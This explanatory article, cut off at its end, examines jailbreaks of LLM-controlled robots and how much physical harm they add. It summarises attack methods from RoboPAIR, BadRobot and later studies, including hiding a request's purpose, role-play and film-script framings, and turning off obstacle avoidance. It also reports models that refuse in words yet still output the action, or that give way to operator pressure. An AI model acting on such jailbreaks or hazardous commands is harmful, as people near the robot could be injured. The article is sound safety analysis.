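# Jailbreaking robots controlled by language models: who could do it, and how much harm it adds

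## How language models control robots

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model, trained on text, that responds to instructions in ordinary language and can write plans or code. An LLM-controlled robot gets at least its plans from such a model. A person gives the robot a spoken or written request, and the model turns it into steps that the robot's other software can carry out. Such robots are still unusual. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), most robots either follow a program for a narrow, repetitive task or are teleoperated, meaning a person drives them directly by phone, joystick or headset.

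Companies train their language models to refuse requests that the models judge harmful. This tendency carries over, at least in part, when an engineer connects the model to a robot. A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that a model does what it would otherwise refuse. How much a jailbreak matters on a robot depends on which part of the robot's system does the refusing and on what else can send commands to the motors.

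### From a spoken order to the motors

When someone in a storeroom tells a robot to fetch a box, the robot's software first has to turn the sound into text. On the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, four microphones feed a speech recogniser that runs on the robot itself. Unitree tells developers that the recogniser outputs the words, the angle they came from, a label for the speaker and a confidence score. The G1's voice assistant responds after a wake phrase or while somebody holds down two buttons on the remote control, and Unitree advises users to stand directly in front of the robot, within one metre. Some newer models need no separate transcription. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released in July 2026, takes in audio, video, images and text and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

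The request then reaches the language model, which acts as a planner and breaks it into smaller steps. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, gives the example of putting an apple in a bowl, which becomes locating, grasping and placing. A plan for fetching a box might be to go to the shelves, take a picture, find the box in the picture, grasp it, come back and put it down. The model can express the plan as a series of function calls or as a short program. Either way, the model outputs text, and the robot has not moved yet.

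That text can only trigger functions on a list that a programmer has drawn up beforehand. In Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, two engineers explain how they connected an earlier Gemini Robotics model to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and had it tidy a living room. They let the model do five things: move between locations, take images, identify objects, grasp them and place them somewhere else. For each action, a small script translated the model's output into commands for Spot's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that the robot's software accepts from other programs. The model could use the actions in whatever order the task required, but it could not add new ones or control Spot beyond what the API offered. Other robots have longer lists. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues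 (2024) counted 24 functions on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that passes transcribed speech to one of OpenAI's GPT models.

The engineers also had to describe each function to the model in plain English, which took some trial and error. A bare instruction such as "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected, so they had to add details, for instance that Spot's front cameras sit too low to give useful pictures of raised surfaces. Small changes in wording made a noticeable difference. This helps developers improve a robot quickly, but it is also a reason why the wording of an order can matter for safety.

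Once the model calls for a grasp, the robot's own low-level control software works out, without the language model, how to move the legs, keep the body balanced and close the gripper, and sends the commands to the motors. Boston Dynamics compares the model to a human operator who drives Spot from a tablet. The operator brings the robot near an object and marks the object on the screen, and Spot's software handles the details. After each action, the model receives a short report, for example that the robot has picked up the object, or that it cannot pick up another one while its hand is full, and adjusts the next step accordingly.

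*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, describes the general design similarly. A planning module generates the steps, a translation module turns them into commands, an execution module moves the hardware, and a feedback loop returns the result to the planner.

### Where refusals and physical limits act

The model refuses at the planning step. If its training leads it to treat a request as harmful, it returns a refusal instead of function calls, and the controller receives nothing to carry out. Developers also train models to refuse some requests because of physical limits rather than malice. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* reports that the model has become better at refusing to generate plans that break physical constraints, such as the weight a robot can carry. Parada describes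 a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe function calls.

The low-level controller handles collision avoidance and limits on contact force. Google DeepMind (2025) counts these among robotics' classic safety measures and notes that the controllers responsible for them are specific to each robot body. The measures deal with distances, forces and balance, not the purpose of a movement. A controller that keeps a robot from walking into people will still let it carry a dangerous object across a room. The planner, by contrast, can take account of what a request means, but it may have too little information about the physical situation. Huang and colleagues give the example of an order to move forward, which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

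Some planners now watch for physical hazards too, so the division is not strict. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card tells users not to use ER 2 for safety-critical work. Researchers have also built checks between the planner and the motors. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several, including RoboGuard, which compares a model's plans with rules for the setting, Safety Chip, which blocks proposed actions that break rules, and CORE, which filters the controller's output. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its own layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which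 is a perfect barrier.

### Planners and vision-language-action models

In the storeroom example, the language model never commands a motor. A vision-language-action model (VLA) comes much closer, because it turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical VLA into three parts. A visual encoder converts the images into numbers, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the control commands. These commands may specify, for example, the speed of the robot's hand or the torque at a joint.

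Mathematically, a VLA is a conditional probability distribution, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l), where aₜ is the robot's action at time t, o₁ to oₜ are the camera images and other sensor readings up to that time, and l is the instruction in ordinary language. Engineers usually train the model on recordings of expert demonstrations, many collected by teleoperation. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the action the demonstrator took in the same situation.

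The planner design came first, in systems such as SayCan and Code as Policies, which used a language model to choose among a robot's skills or to write its programs. Li and colleagues see the turning point as RT-2, which represented robot actions as tokens, the same small units in which a language model produces text. A person or another program can check a planner's list of steps or code before the robot moves, but a VLA outputs a stream of control values, which is harder to check for intent. A VLA can also inherit weaknesses from the language model inside it, and Li and colleagues point out that these include sensitivity to jailbreaks.

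Many current systems use both a planner and a VLA. In Google's 2026 release, Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks with the user, plans the task and tracks progress, while a separate VLA moves the robot's body. Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with a person in place of the VLA, who carried out the model's steps by remote control. In a combined system, the planner can still refuse before the VLA receives any instruction.

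### Other ways to command the same robot

People can usually control a robot without going through its language model. One example is the Go2, which Unitree sells to consumers as well as laboratories. Its phone app has an AI mode for conversation with a GPT model, but Unitree also advertises remote driving, preset movements such as dancing and jumping, and a graphical editor in which a child can program the robot by dragging blocks. A separate remote control has joysticks and, according to the manual from Unitree (2023), a key that turns automatic obstacle avoidance on or off. Joystick commands do not pass through a language model, so the model cannot refuse them.

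Voice control does not always involve an LLM. The education and research version of the Go2 has a voice module with a fixed set of phrases, which Unitree says include "move forward" and "turn on obstacle avoidance". Some users leave this feature off. The University of Melbourne warns in the user guide for its robot dog that voice commands are unreliable and may trigger by accident.

Programmers can command the robot without its language model by using the developer interface, or software development kit (SDK), a set of tools from the manufacturer. Unitree offers one for the Go2 and two of its other robots, and a separate kit for the protocol that its motors use. Owners of the Pro version of the Go2 can't use the SDK, which works only with the Edu version, according to *Use custom app to do operations like with Unitree mobile app*, a thread on the support forum of the robot distributor MYBOTSHOP.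 The engineers behind the Spot demonstration also used the developer interface, putting a language model where a programmer's own code would normally go.

A robot can also be reached through its manufacturer's cloud service, meaning the servers it contacts over the internet. Unitree delivers new software to the Go2 this way, and the G1 needs an internet connection to reach its GPT model. Without a connection, the G1 uses a simpler offline voice mode. Anyone who could send a robot false updates could influence everything that the updates can change.

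The most complete form of access is root access, which is full control of the robot's onboard computer. A person with root access could add to the list of permitted functions, rewrite the language model's standing instructions, or bypass the model entirely.

### Three kinds of attacker

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Researchers studying LLM-controlled robots usually classify attackers by what they know about the system. Huang and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the whole system, including the model's internal weights, from gray-box attackers, who know parts of it, and black-box attackers, who can only give the robot input and see what happens. These categories are useful for comparing techniques, but they do not establish who could use those techniques against a deployed robot,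 because knowing how a robot works is different from having access to it. For example, the owner of a robot dog may have its remote control but know nothing about the model inside it.

For that purpose, it is more useful to sort attackers by access. An owner has legitimate control of the robot, and here the term includes an employee who operates it for a company. A remote attacker has no such right and breaks in over a network or a radio link. Someone who breaks in by radio from across the street still counts as a remote attacker, because the break-in gives them control. A bystander has no credentials and does not break in, but is close enough for the robot's microphones or cameras to pick up what they say or show.

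A bystander would often use prompt injection, which means getting a model to obey text or speech that did not come from its authorised user. For example, a bystander could put a written sign in front of a robot's camera. The request does not have to be harmful. A stranger who gets a delivery robot to turn around has used prompt injection, even if the model would have followed the same instruction from its owner. If the model would have refused the owner too, the stranger also needs a jailbreak.

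People disagree about what a successful jailbreak changes. Robey and colleagues, whose RoboPAIR method got three LLM-controlled systems to take or plan harmful actions, argue that jailbreaks are now a physical danger as well as a source of harmful text. Others argue that a robot's owner gains little by jailbreaking its language model, since the owner can often drive or program the robot to do the same thing. A third group worries more about ordinary software flaws, because a remote attacker who gets root access does not need to jailbreak the model.

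One way to compare these views is to ask about marginal risk, the expected harm that a new route adds to the baseline of what attackers could already do without it. That baseline differs from one attacker to the next. If an owner talks a robot into ramming a door that he could have rammed with the joystick, the jailbreak has added little or nothing to the damage. But if the robot accepts voice commands from strangers, the same jailbreak might give a bystander, who has no joystick, a degree of control that they could not otherwise get.

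## The case that jailbroken robots are a new physical danger

The University of Pennsylvania engineers who built RoboPAIR think jailbreaking a robot is more serious than jailbreaking a chatbot, because a robot can carry out the harmful act itself. A jailbroken chatbot produces text, and somebody has to act on that text before anyone gets hurt. In *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, a blog post about the project, Robey adds that people can find most of that text by searching the internet.

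Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whoever reads them, but the harm from a robot's movement also depends on its surroundings, which the wording of a request may not reveal. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The tilt and the flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, and the injury may be irreversible. A model trained to refuse harmful wording can therefore miss many harmful orders. Vijay Kumar, one of RoboPAIR's developers, likewise describes today's guardrails as "designed for pixels, not physics" in the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*.

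Barez thinks older safety methods don't solve this problem. A factory robot repeats a known movement, so engineers can map its path and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it, but a robot that plans on the spot has no fixed path. Its low-level controller can still limit speed and force, but on many robots the language model's refusal is the only safeguard that depends on what a movement is for, and a jailbreak removes it.

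Robey and colleagues chose the Unitree Go2 robot dog as a target as part of their argument. They cite news reports that police in the United States and forces in active war zones have used it, and that others have fitted it with guns and flamethrowers. One version, the Thermonator, carries a flamethrower and costs less than $10,000. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that a YouTuber got one to shoot flames at him with a voice command. Choi doesn't mention the YouTuber having to get around a refusal, so the episode is better evidence of what the hardware can do than of what a jailbreak adds.

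### The RoboPAIR experiments

Robey and colleagues tested three systems in 2024. Dolphins, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is an open-source model that uses a short driving video to plan what the car should do. The researchers used GPT-4o as the planner for the Jackal, a wheeled research robot from Clearpath Robotics. The Go2 was the only consumer product of the three, and its voice assistant appeared to use GPT-3.5.

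For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful actions. Those for Dolphins included driving through pedestrians on a crosswalk, driving off a bridge and ignoring a red light. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included blocking an emergency exit during a fire, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, spying on people in a room and colliding with someone. The researchers tried each method of asking five times per action, or 35 times on each system.

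The simplest method was a direct request that stated the harmful purpose. When the model refused, the researchers could ask again for the movement without mentioning the purpose. They called this an in-context jailbreak, because the refused request, which stated the purpose, was still in the conversation. They also tried a fixed template written by hand to override refusals, and PAIR, an automated method that three of them had earlier helped develop for chatbots.

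PAIR uses one language model to jailbreak another. An attacker model writes a request, the target responds, and a judge model scores the response from one to ten by how fully it complies with the harmful request. The attacker then uses the score to write a better request. This works well on chatbots but poorly on robots, because the attacker tends to elicit stories or explanations rather than actions, or calls to functions the robot does not have. RoboPAIR corrects both faults by giving the attacker a description of the robot's real functions and adding another model that scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. The process stops when both scores reach ten or after ten rounds. Two human experts checked the results.

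The table gives the number of successes out of 35.

| System | Direct request | Plain restatement | Fixed template | PAIR | RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 | A written plan for dangerous driving |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 | The planner's output or the robot's actions |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 | Physical movement |

The models' refusal training carried over to the robots to some extent. The Jackal and the Go2 refused nearly every direct request, and all five of Dolphins' failures came from one task, driving past a stop sign. But rewording a request usually got past the refusals. Plain restatements worked almost as well as RoboPAIR, and Robey and colleagues themselves asked whether an automated attack was necessary.

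The last column matters as much as the numbers, because success rates measure how often a system did what the attacker asked, but not how much damage the action would have done. Dolphins never drove a car, so all 35 of its successes were text. In the researchers' example of the Jackal's bomb task, the planner inspected part of its map, found a person there and named the spot as a good place for the bomb. The Go2 did move, but its bomb task consisted of walking forward one metre and sitting down.

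The perfect score also comes from a small, hand-picked set of tasks. If the 35 attempts had been independent, that score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 90%. But each task appears five times, so the attempts were not independent and the uncertainty is larger. Even so, the jump from 3 successes to 35 on the same robot is far too big to be due to chance.

Two of the Go2's tasks come closer to real harm than the bomb task does. In the surveillance task, the robot could back away, lie down, take a picture and report the people in it, which would be enough for spying. It did so in two of five attempts when the researchers simply asked. In the collision task, the researchers got the language model to call a function on the Go2's list that turns off obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into anything in its path. On a robot built this way, a jailbreak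 can defeat both the model's refusal and the collision protection.

### Who could have carried out these attacks

An attacker using RoboPAIR needs to know what functions the robot has, and Unitree doesn't publish the Go2's function list or the standing instructions given to its assistant. The researchers extracted both from the assistant. They then ran the attack on a computer, using OpenAI's models with the same instructions, and read the successful requests aloud into Unitree's iPhone app.

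For this attack, which they call black-box, Robey and colleagues had the robot and a phone that controlled it, so they had an owner's access rather than a stranger's. On the Jackal, they typed requests into the planner's chat window and knew its instructions and design. Attacking Dolphins takes no robot, because anyone can download the model, but downloading it gives no control over anyone else's car.

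The researchers conceded that the attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access, which "significantly increases the barrier to entry". They wrote that the technology did not pose a truly catastrophic risk yet, because all three systems lacked the awareness of their surroundings and the reasoning ability to do harm without carefully targeted requests in specific situations.

These concessions may not all hold as models improve. The models in the 2024 tests are now several generations old, and a stronger planner could need less guidance from the attacker. But it would not give a stranger access to somebody's phone, so the danger will not spread beyond people who already control a robot unless access changes too.

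Amin Karbasi of Yale University and the security company Robust Intelligence, who had no part in the study, told Choi at the time that LLM-controlled robots "can pose a serious, tangible threat". George Pappas, the senior member of the Pennsylvania group, said in a statement quoted in Digital Trends' *AI-controlled robots can be jailbroken, and the results could be disastrous* that language models were "just not safe enough when integrated with the physical world".

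### BadRobot and the gap between words and actions

A second team, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), reached similar conclusions in *BadRobot*, working mainly with robot arms. They wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions in seven categories, including physical harm, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage. They gave these requests to five models, each set up as a robot's planner, and counted how often the model output the harmful action.

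The researchers first tried existing chatbot jailbreaks. On GPT-4-turbo, five types of these succeeded between 1% and 14% of the time, compared with about 25% for direct requests. The borrowed text clashed with the model's instructions to act as a robot assistant, so the model might agree to misbehave and then plan no action. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a jailbreak copied from an internet forum to make a robot move.

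Zhang and colleagues therefore designed three methods for robots. The contextual method gives the model a character to play. The misalignment method exploits a gap between a model's verbal reply and the action it outputs. The deception method describes a harmful act as ordinary movements, without naming the result. The table shows average success rates over the seven categories.

| Model | Direct request | Contextual | Misalignment | Deception |
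|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

The misalignment results show that a planner can refuse a request and still send the robot's controller actions to carry out. Zhang and colleagues' planners returned both a sentence for the user and a list of actions for the robot. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes apologised and declined in the sentence but still listed the action it had declined. A person would hear such a robot refuse and then see it move. Zhang and colleagues think this happens partly because safety training contains far more examples of ordinary language than of code.

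Even in 2024, the success rate for jailbreaking a robot depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o was no better than GPT-4-turbo at refusing direct requests, but the contextual method worked only about half as often on GPT-4o.

The team also tested two real arms, a UR3e from Universal Robots and a smaller myCobot from Elephant Robotics, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner and speech as the input. They used five requests from each category. On average, the BadRobot methods succeeded 68.57% of the time, equivalent to 24 out of 35 requests, compared with 22.85%, or 8 out of 35, for direct requests. The attacks tripled the success rate but worked slightly less well than in the software tests.

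The paper gives two different accounts of who could do this. Its threat model assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the system and talks to the robot as any user might. But its ethics statement says the attacks require expert-level physical access to the robot, carefully designed requests, no basic safety monitoring, and surroundings that already contain what the attack needs, such as a weapon within the arm's reach. Both accounts can be true of a laboratory where the researchers own the arm and have set it up to obey whoever is speaking. They don't establish whether a visitor could do the same to a robot in somebody else's building.

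### The wider risk claims

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) used these laboratory results to make an argument to policymakers. They list physical harm alongside informational, economic and social risks, and separate deliberate harm from accidents. Armies do not yet use fully autonomous robots widely in combat, so Perlo and colleagues see the immediate danger in products already on sale, such as AI-controlled robot dogs and driving assistants. They argue that these products inherit the jailbreak weaknesses of the models inside them, and that a malicious person could exploit this to do irreversible harm, for example by detonating explosives or deliberately hitting people. They think VLAs can be attacked in more ways, because a scene or an instruction could lead to a dangerous movement that defences built for text or images alone would miss.

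They also expect the possible harm to become more severe as robots become more capable and more common, and they want governments to act before that happens. Another possible harm is spying, because a robot can carry cameras and microphones from room to room, whereas a fixed security camera sees one place.

The claim that robots inherit jailbreak weaknesses has good support, since RoboPAIR and BadRobot both demonstrated it on working machines. The example of detonating explosives goes further than the experiments. In the RoboPAIR bomb tasks, the Jackal picked a location and the Go2 walked and sat down, but neither detonated anything. An attacker would still have to obtain a bomb and attach it to the robot, which is the hardest and most dangerous part of the crime. The prediction about severity is reasonable, but it depends on how many robots people buy, what those robots can lift or reach,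 and who can give them orders.

Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied robot safety for decades and that many of the risks extend those posed by AI systems without bodies. In their view, robots are distinctive because a mistake or an attack can cause injury directly.

The group repeated the argument in *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper calling for layered safeguards that take account of a robot's surroundings. Pappas told Penn Today that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, had progressed substantially for chatbots but not for robots. Barez, writing for a general audience in June 2026, described tests in which robots rejected openly malicious commands but accepted the same requests when they were framed as dialogue for a film script. In one test, a commercial robot dog identified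 crowds as places to put an explosive device.

These publications should not count as separate confirmations. Robey, Perlo and Barez co-wrote both the 2025 and the 2026 papers, and Robey had worked with Pappas and Kumar on RoboPAIR. Barez gives no success rates and describes the same pattern that RoboPAIR had already found in 2024.

### Whether the results hold on current models

Companies have replaced almost all the models in the 2024 experiments, so the percentages from those experiments are weak evidence by themselves about a robot on sale today. Some later publications also describe old models. For example, Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reported that every model in one study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. That study appeared in a journal in 2025 but was already available as a preprint in 2024.

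*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing systems, and it applies four attacks, including versions of BadRobot and RoboPAIR, to newer models that process both images and text. Its 18 categories of harm are based on industrial safety standards, Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and reports of real incidents. Each test image comes with a harmful goal and a harmless one, such as smashing a water bottle on a counter and putting it away in a drawer. The pairing exposes a weakness in earlier tests, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if researchers counted only harmful requests. But the benchmark scores a model's response to an image without requiring a robot to move, so it tests the planner rather than the whole machine.

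Most recent robot-control experiments made harmful requests without a jailbreak, so they cannot show whether RoboPAIR would still succeed 35 times out of 35. They do test whether better chatbots refuse more reliably when they control a robot, and the argument that jailbroken robots are a new danger depends partly on the answer.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found that models refused dangerous requests less often when controlling a robot than in text. They tested seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five tasks with a two-armed robot. One task involved stabbing a baby doll. The others sounded more routine but involved dangerous combinations of objects, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but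 only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot by commanding the position of its grippers.

The results on the real robot were almost the same. Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the grippers. Three of the models also controlled the joints in 252 other trials and refused 41% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the physical robot, although it had refused every text request.

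Sometimes the models did not recognise the object, as when two of them described the doll as a bag. In other cases they recognised the hazard and carried on. Claude Fable 5.1 read both chemical labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials with gripper control and went ahead in 18 of those 21. Missing information cannot fully explain why models went ahead, because giving the simulated robot's model a list of the objects left its refusal rate at 18%.

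These figures don't show that robots have become much less safe since the Go2 carried out 3 of 35 direct requests, because the requests were too different. Robey and colleagues' direct requests spelled out the harmful purpose, while most of Sun and colleagues' did not. Sun and colleagues' one openly violent task, stabbing a doll, drew refusals in 70 of 118 real trials, compared with none in 120 for putting a screwdriver in a toaster. They admit that stabbing a doll hurts nobody. They also used only one wording per task, and the 2024 results show how much wording can matter.

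A further study found no refusals. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, let OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, control a robot arm by writing programs for it. They tested three models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, on 36 simulated tasks. When the user openly wanted something harmful, the attack succeeded in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting. In the remaining cases, the agent tried the task but failed to complete it. These percentages correspond to seven or eight cases per setting, too few to rank the models with any confidence. In another category, an outsider hid instructions in emails, software updates or other material that the agent read during its work. These attacks succeeded in at least 81% of cases for every model.

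Sun and Zhang then ran five tasks on a real arm with GPT-6 Astra, once each, and the agent completed all five. Three were offensive drawings on a whiteboard, including a Nazi flag. In the other two, the arm wet a bare memory module, a computer part, after instructions the researchers classed as innocent. This is good evidence that the refusals can disappear on real hardware, but weak evidence of physical danger to people, since the worst damage was a ruined computer part.

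*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a much larger set of simulated tests, provides the clearest counter-evidence. Alt gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard. In one scene, the instruction was to put anything that needed to stay cold into a laboratory fridge, and one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture. Each task appeared in six forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The tests covered 11,480 episodes, including harmless tasks used as controls. The share of hazardous tasks that ended in the dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

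That rise came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models, which people can use only through the companies that own them, showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

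Alt's tests also included mild persuasion. If the model declined, a simulated operator pushed back up to three times, first reassuring it, then claiming authority, and finally complaining about the consequences of refusing. The models gave way about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. Such persuasion is far cruder than RoboPAIR, and a real owner might say the same things without wishing to cause harm.

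Sun and colleagues' results and Alt's are hard to reconcile for the closed models. Both tested GPT-6 Astra, and both used hazards that the model had to notice on its own. One difference is that Alt's simulated robot offered ready-made skills such as picking and pouring, whereas Sun and colleagues' main tests made the model steer the grippers from camera images. Steering may leave the model less able to consider consequences. But refusals were also rare, at 25%, when Sun and colleagues had models write programs with ready-made pick-and-place functions, so the type of control probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results. It is unclear whether the most widely used models lose their refusals on robots in general or only under certain kinds of control, and it will remain so until someone runs the same tasks through both set-ups.

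## The case that jailbreaking adds little to an owner's existing controls

A model's refusal only stops people who have no other way to make the robot do the same thing, and an owner usually has several. RoboHorizon's *AI 'Jailbreak' Hype Masks Real Robot Threat*, an unsigned article on a robotics news site, asks why a malicious person would go to the trouble of a jailbreak when they could simply log in and drive the robot. Much of the evidence for this view comes from researchers who draw the opposite conclusion, above all the developers of RoboPAIR. For owners, the argument has four premises:

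1. An owner can drive the robot by app or joystick, and can often program it too, without going through the language model.
2. A jailbroken model can only use functions that the robot's software already offers.
3. An owner who wants the model's help can often avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose of the request, or can connect a model that rarely refuses.
4. Cheaper tools, such as drones and remote-controlled vehicles, already serve most of the same harmful ends.

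If all of this is true, jailbreaking a robot adds little to the harm its owner could already do with it, though the robot may still be dangerous.

RoboHorizon does not distinguish owners from intruders. Its proposed remedies, including encrypted connections and multi-factor authentication for operators, would help keep out intruders, but the argument here is about owners, who have valid logins.

### What an owner can do without a jailbreak

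A jailbreak makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but the model can still trigger only the actions that the robot's software accepts. Robey explains that the Jackal's planner could not adjust the sensors, bypass the API or control any of the robot's conventional software. A jailbreak therefore gives an owner only the actions they could not already trigger by other means. An owner with full use of the API can already trigger every action that the jailbroken model can, so the jailbreak adds none.

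The same reasoning applies to VLAs. According to Li and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that text jailbreaks could reach the full action space of commonly used VLAs, meaning every movement command the model can output, and that the effect often lasted over longer tasks. This would be a large gain for someone with no other control of the robot, but an owner who can send movement commands directly already has the same range.

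How much a jailbreak adds to an owner's control of the Go2 depends on the version. Most of the functions available to the robot's assistant are simple movements, such as walking, sitting and dancing, but it can also answer questions about what the camera sees, which is useful if nobody is watching. An owner of the Edu version can use the SDK to write programs that move the robot and connect a different language model to them. An owner of the Pro version has no SDK, and so loses some automation, but can still produce most of the same movements with the app and the remote control.

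Outside programmers have been attaching language models to robots for years. In April 2023, a team connected ChatGPT to Boston Dynamics' Spot, according to The Robot Report. The hardware can be cheap. Tangermann reports in *ChatGPT Can Now Control a Robot Arm* that two researchers at UC Berkeley and ETH Zurich used GPT-4o to control two $120 robot arms and taught them to wipe up a spill in four days.

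Those two were roboticists, and an ordinary owner might take much longer. Dell's *Teaching a Robot to Dance* describes a man named Chaiet, who had no experience of robotics when he started in September 2025. He built a free tool that turns a phone video of a person dancing into movements for the G1, and published a set of dance and karate moves for it. Dell was promoting its own computers, and Chaiet had two robots and a small lab, so his case shows what a determined newcomer can do but may not be typical of buyers.

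Ramzi Asfour, an engineer at Queen's University in Canada, describes the G1 as a robot that people can talk to and program. In the university's *I Hung Out With a G1 Humanoid Robot for a Day*, he expects that people there will first use it by remote control, with independent work as a long-term goal.

An owner who connects a model to a robot can also choose one that seldom refuses. The open-weight models in Alt's tests carried out most of the hazardous tasks when they controlled a robot arm. If the owner runs such a model on their own computer, no company can cut off their access.

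Companies can block an owner from using models they host themselves. Futurism reported that a developer called STS 3D had used OpenAI's technology in a motorised rifle mount that responded to voice commands. OpenAI cut off the developer's access, citing its ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. This kind of control doesn't depend on the model refusing, but it leaves the owner with the rifle and the motors. One commenter in *Hobbyist Builds AI-Assisted Rifle Robot Using ChatGPT*, an online discussion of the project, called the AI part "a sideshow" because the language model was not needed to track a target. Such a machine may depend little on the model, though a forum comment is not strong evidence of that.

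### Leaving out the purpose

Even an owner who uses the built-in model may not need an elaborate jailbreak. The harmful tasks in the RoboPAIR experiments were mostly ordinary movements, so plain restatements worked almost as well as the automated attack. Robey concludes that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

Robey treats this finding as a reason to build models that take account of the robot's surroundings. A sceptic can use it to argue that the refusal did little to stop an owner anyway, so defeating it changes little. Both conclusions are reasonable because whether the robot is safe is a separate question from what the jailbreak adds.

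Restatement worked better on some tasks than others. All three of its failures on the Jackal were on covert surveillance, where it succeeded in two of five attempts and RoboPAIR succeeded in all five. Its one failure on the Go2 was on searching for weapons. Perhaps the purpose is harder to leave out when the model has to work out what to look for or how to stay unnoticed, but five attempts per task are too few to tell.

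Huang and colleagues note that methods such as RoboPAIR take a lot of computing and require significant access to the target model. This supports the sceptical view, since a person with that much access to a robot will often have easier ways to control it. But the limitation applies to automated attacks, and a person can reword a request by hand without heavy computing or significant access.

The premise about leaving out the purpose is weaker for some current models. In Alt's tests, GPT-6 Astra usually avoided hazards that its instructions did not mention. A model that recognises danger from the scene may refuse an order even if the owner never states a bad intention. Sun and colleagues found far fewer refusals from the same model, so nobody can yet rely on this protection. If it becomes dependable, owners who can't replace the model will have more to gain from a real jailbreak than the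 2024 experiments suggest.

### The Thermonator

Robey uses the Thermonator, the robot dog with a flamethrower, to show how much harm an AI-controlled robot could do. It also supports the sceptic's case that jailbreaking adds little, because its buyers get direct control of the flames. The War Zone's *Meet The Flamethrowing Robodog Named Thermonator* gives a price of $9,420 and a flame length of 30 feet, and reports that the operator uses a first-person-view controller. Sherin Shibu writes in Entrepreneur that the owner's smartphone is the remote control, and Robey likewise reports that the Go2's app can control the robot. None of these accounts mentions a language model that could block a command to fire.

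Buyers face few legal obstacles either. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Thermonator isn't classified as a weapon, and that its suggested uses include wildlife control, farming, clearing snow and ice, and entertainment. Its manufacturer, Throwflame, sells it to consumers in every US state except Maryland, according to IoT World Today's *Flamethrowing Robot Dog Goes on Sale*.

Most of the danger comes from the flamethrower, which alone costs up to $899, less than a tenth of the price of the whole machine. Robotic Gizmos' *Thermonator Flamethrower Robot Dog*, a short product post, says the flamethrower has a remote control with a range of 350 feet and can also be mounted on a tripod or a utility vehicle. A buyer who wants to start a fire from a distance therefore doesn't need the robot dog, let alone its language model.

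A jailbreak may not be able to fire the flamethrower, because the list of functions that Robey and his colleagues extracted from the Go2's assistant does not include one for it. Unless somebody had connected the trigger to the assistant, a jailbroken model could make the robot dog walk towards a person but could not fire the flamethrower.

This makes the voice command that Choi reported hard to interpret. Someone may have added voice control for the video, or a person holding the controller may have responded to the YouTuber's words. Robey mentions that the YouTuber, IShowSpeed, wore a fire-resistant suit and that firefighters were on set throughout.

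### The pellet-gun video

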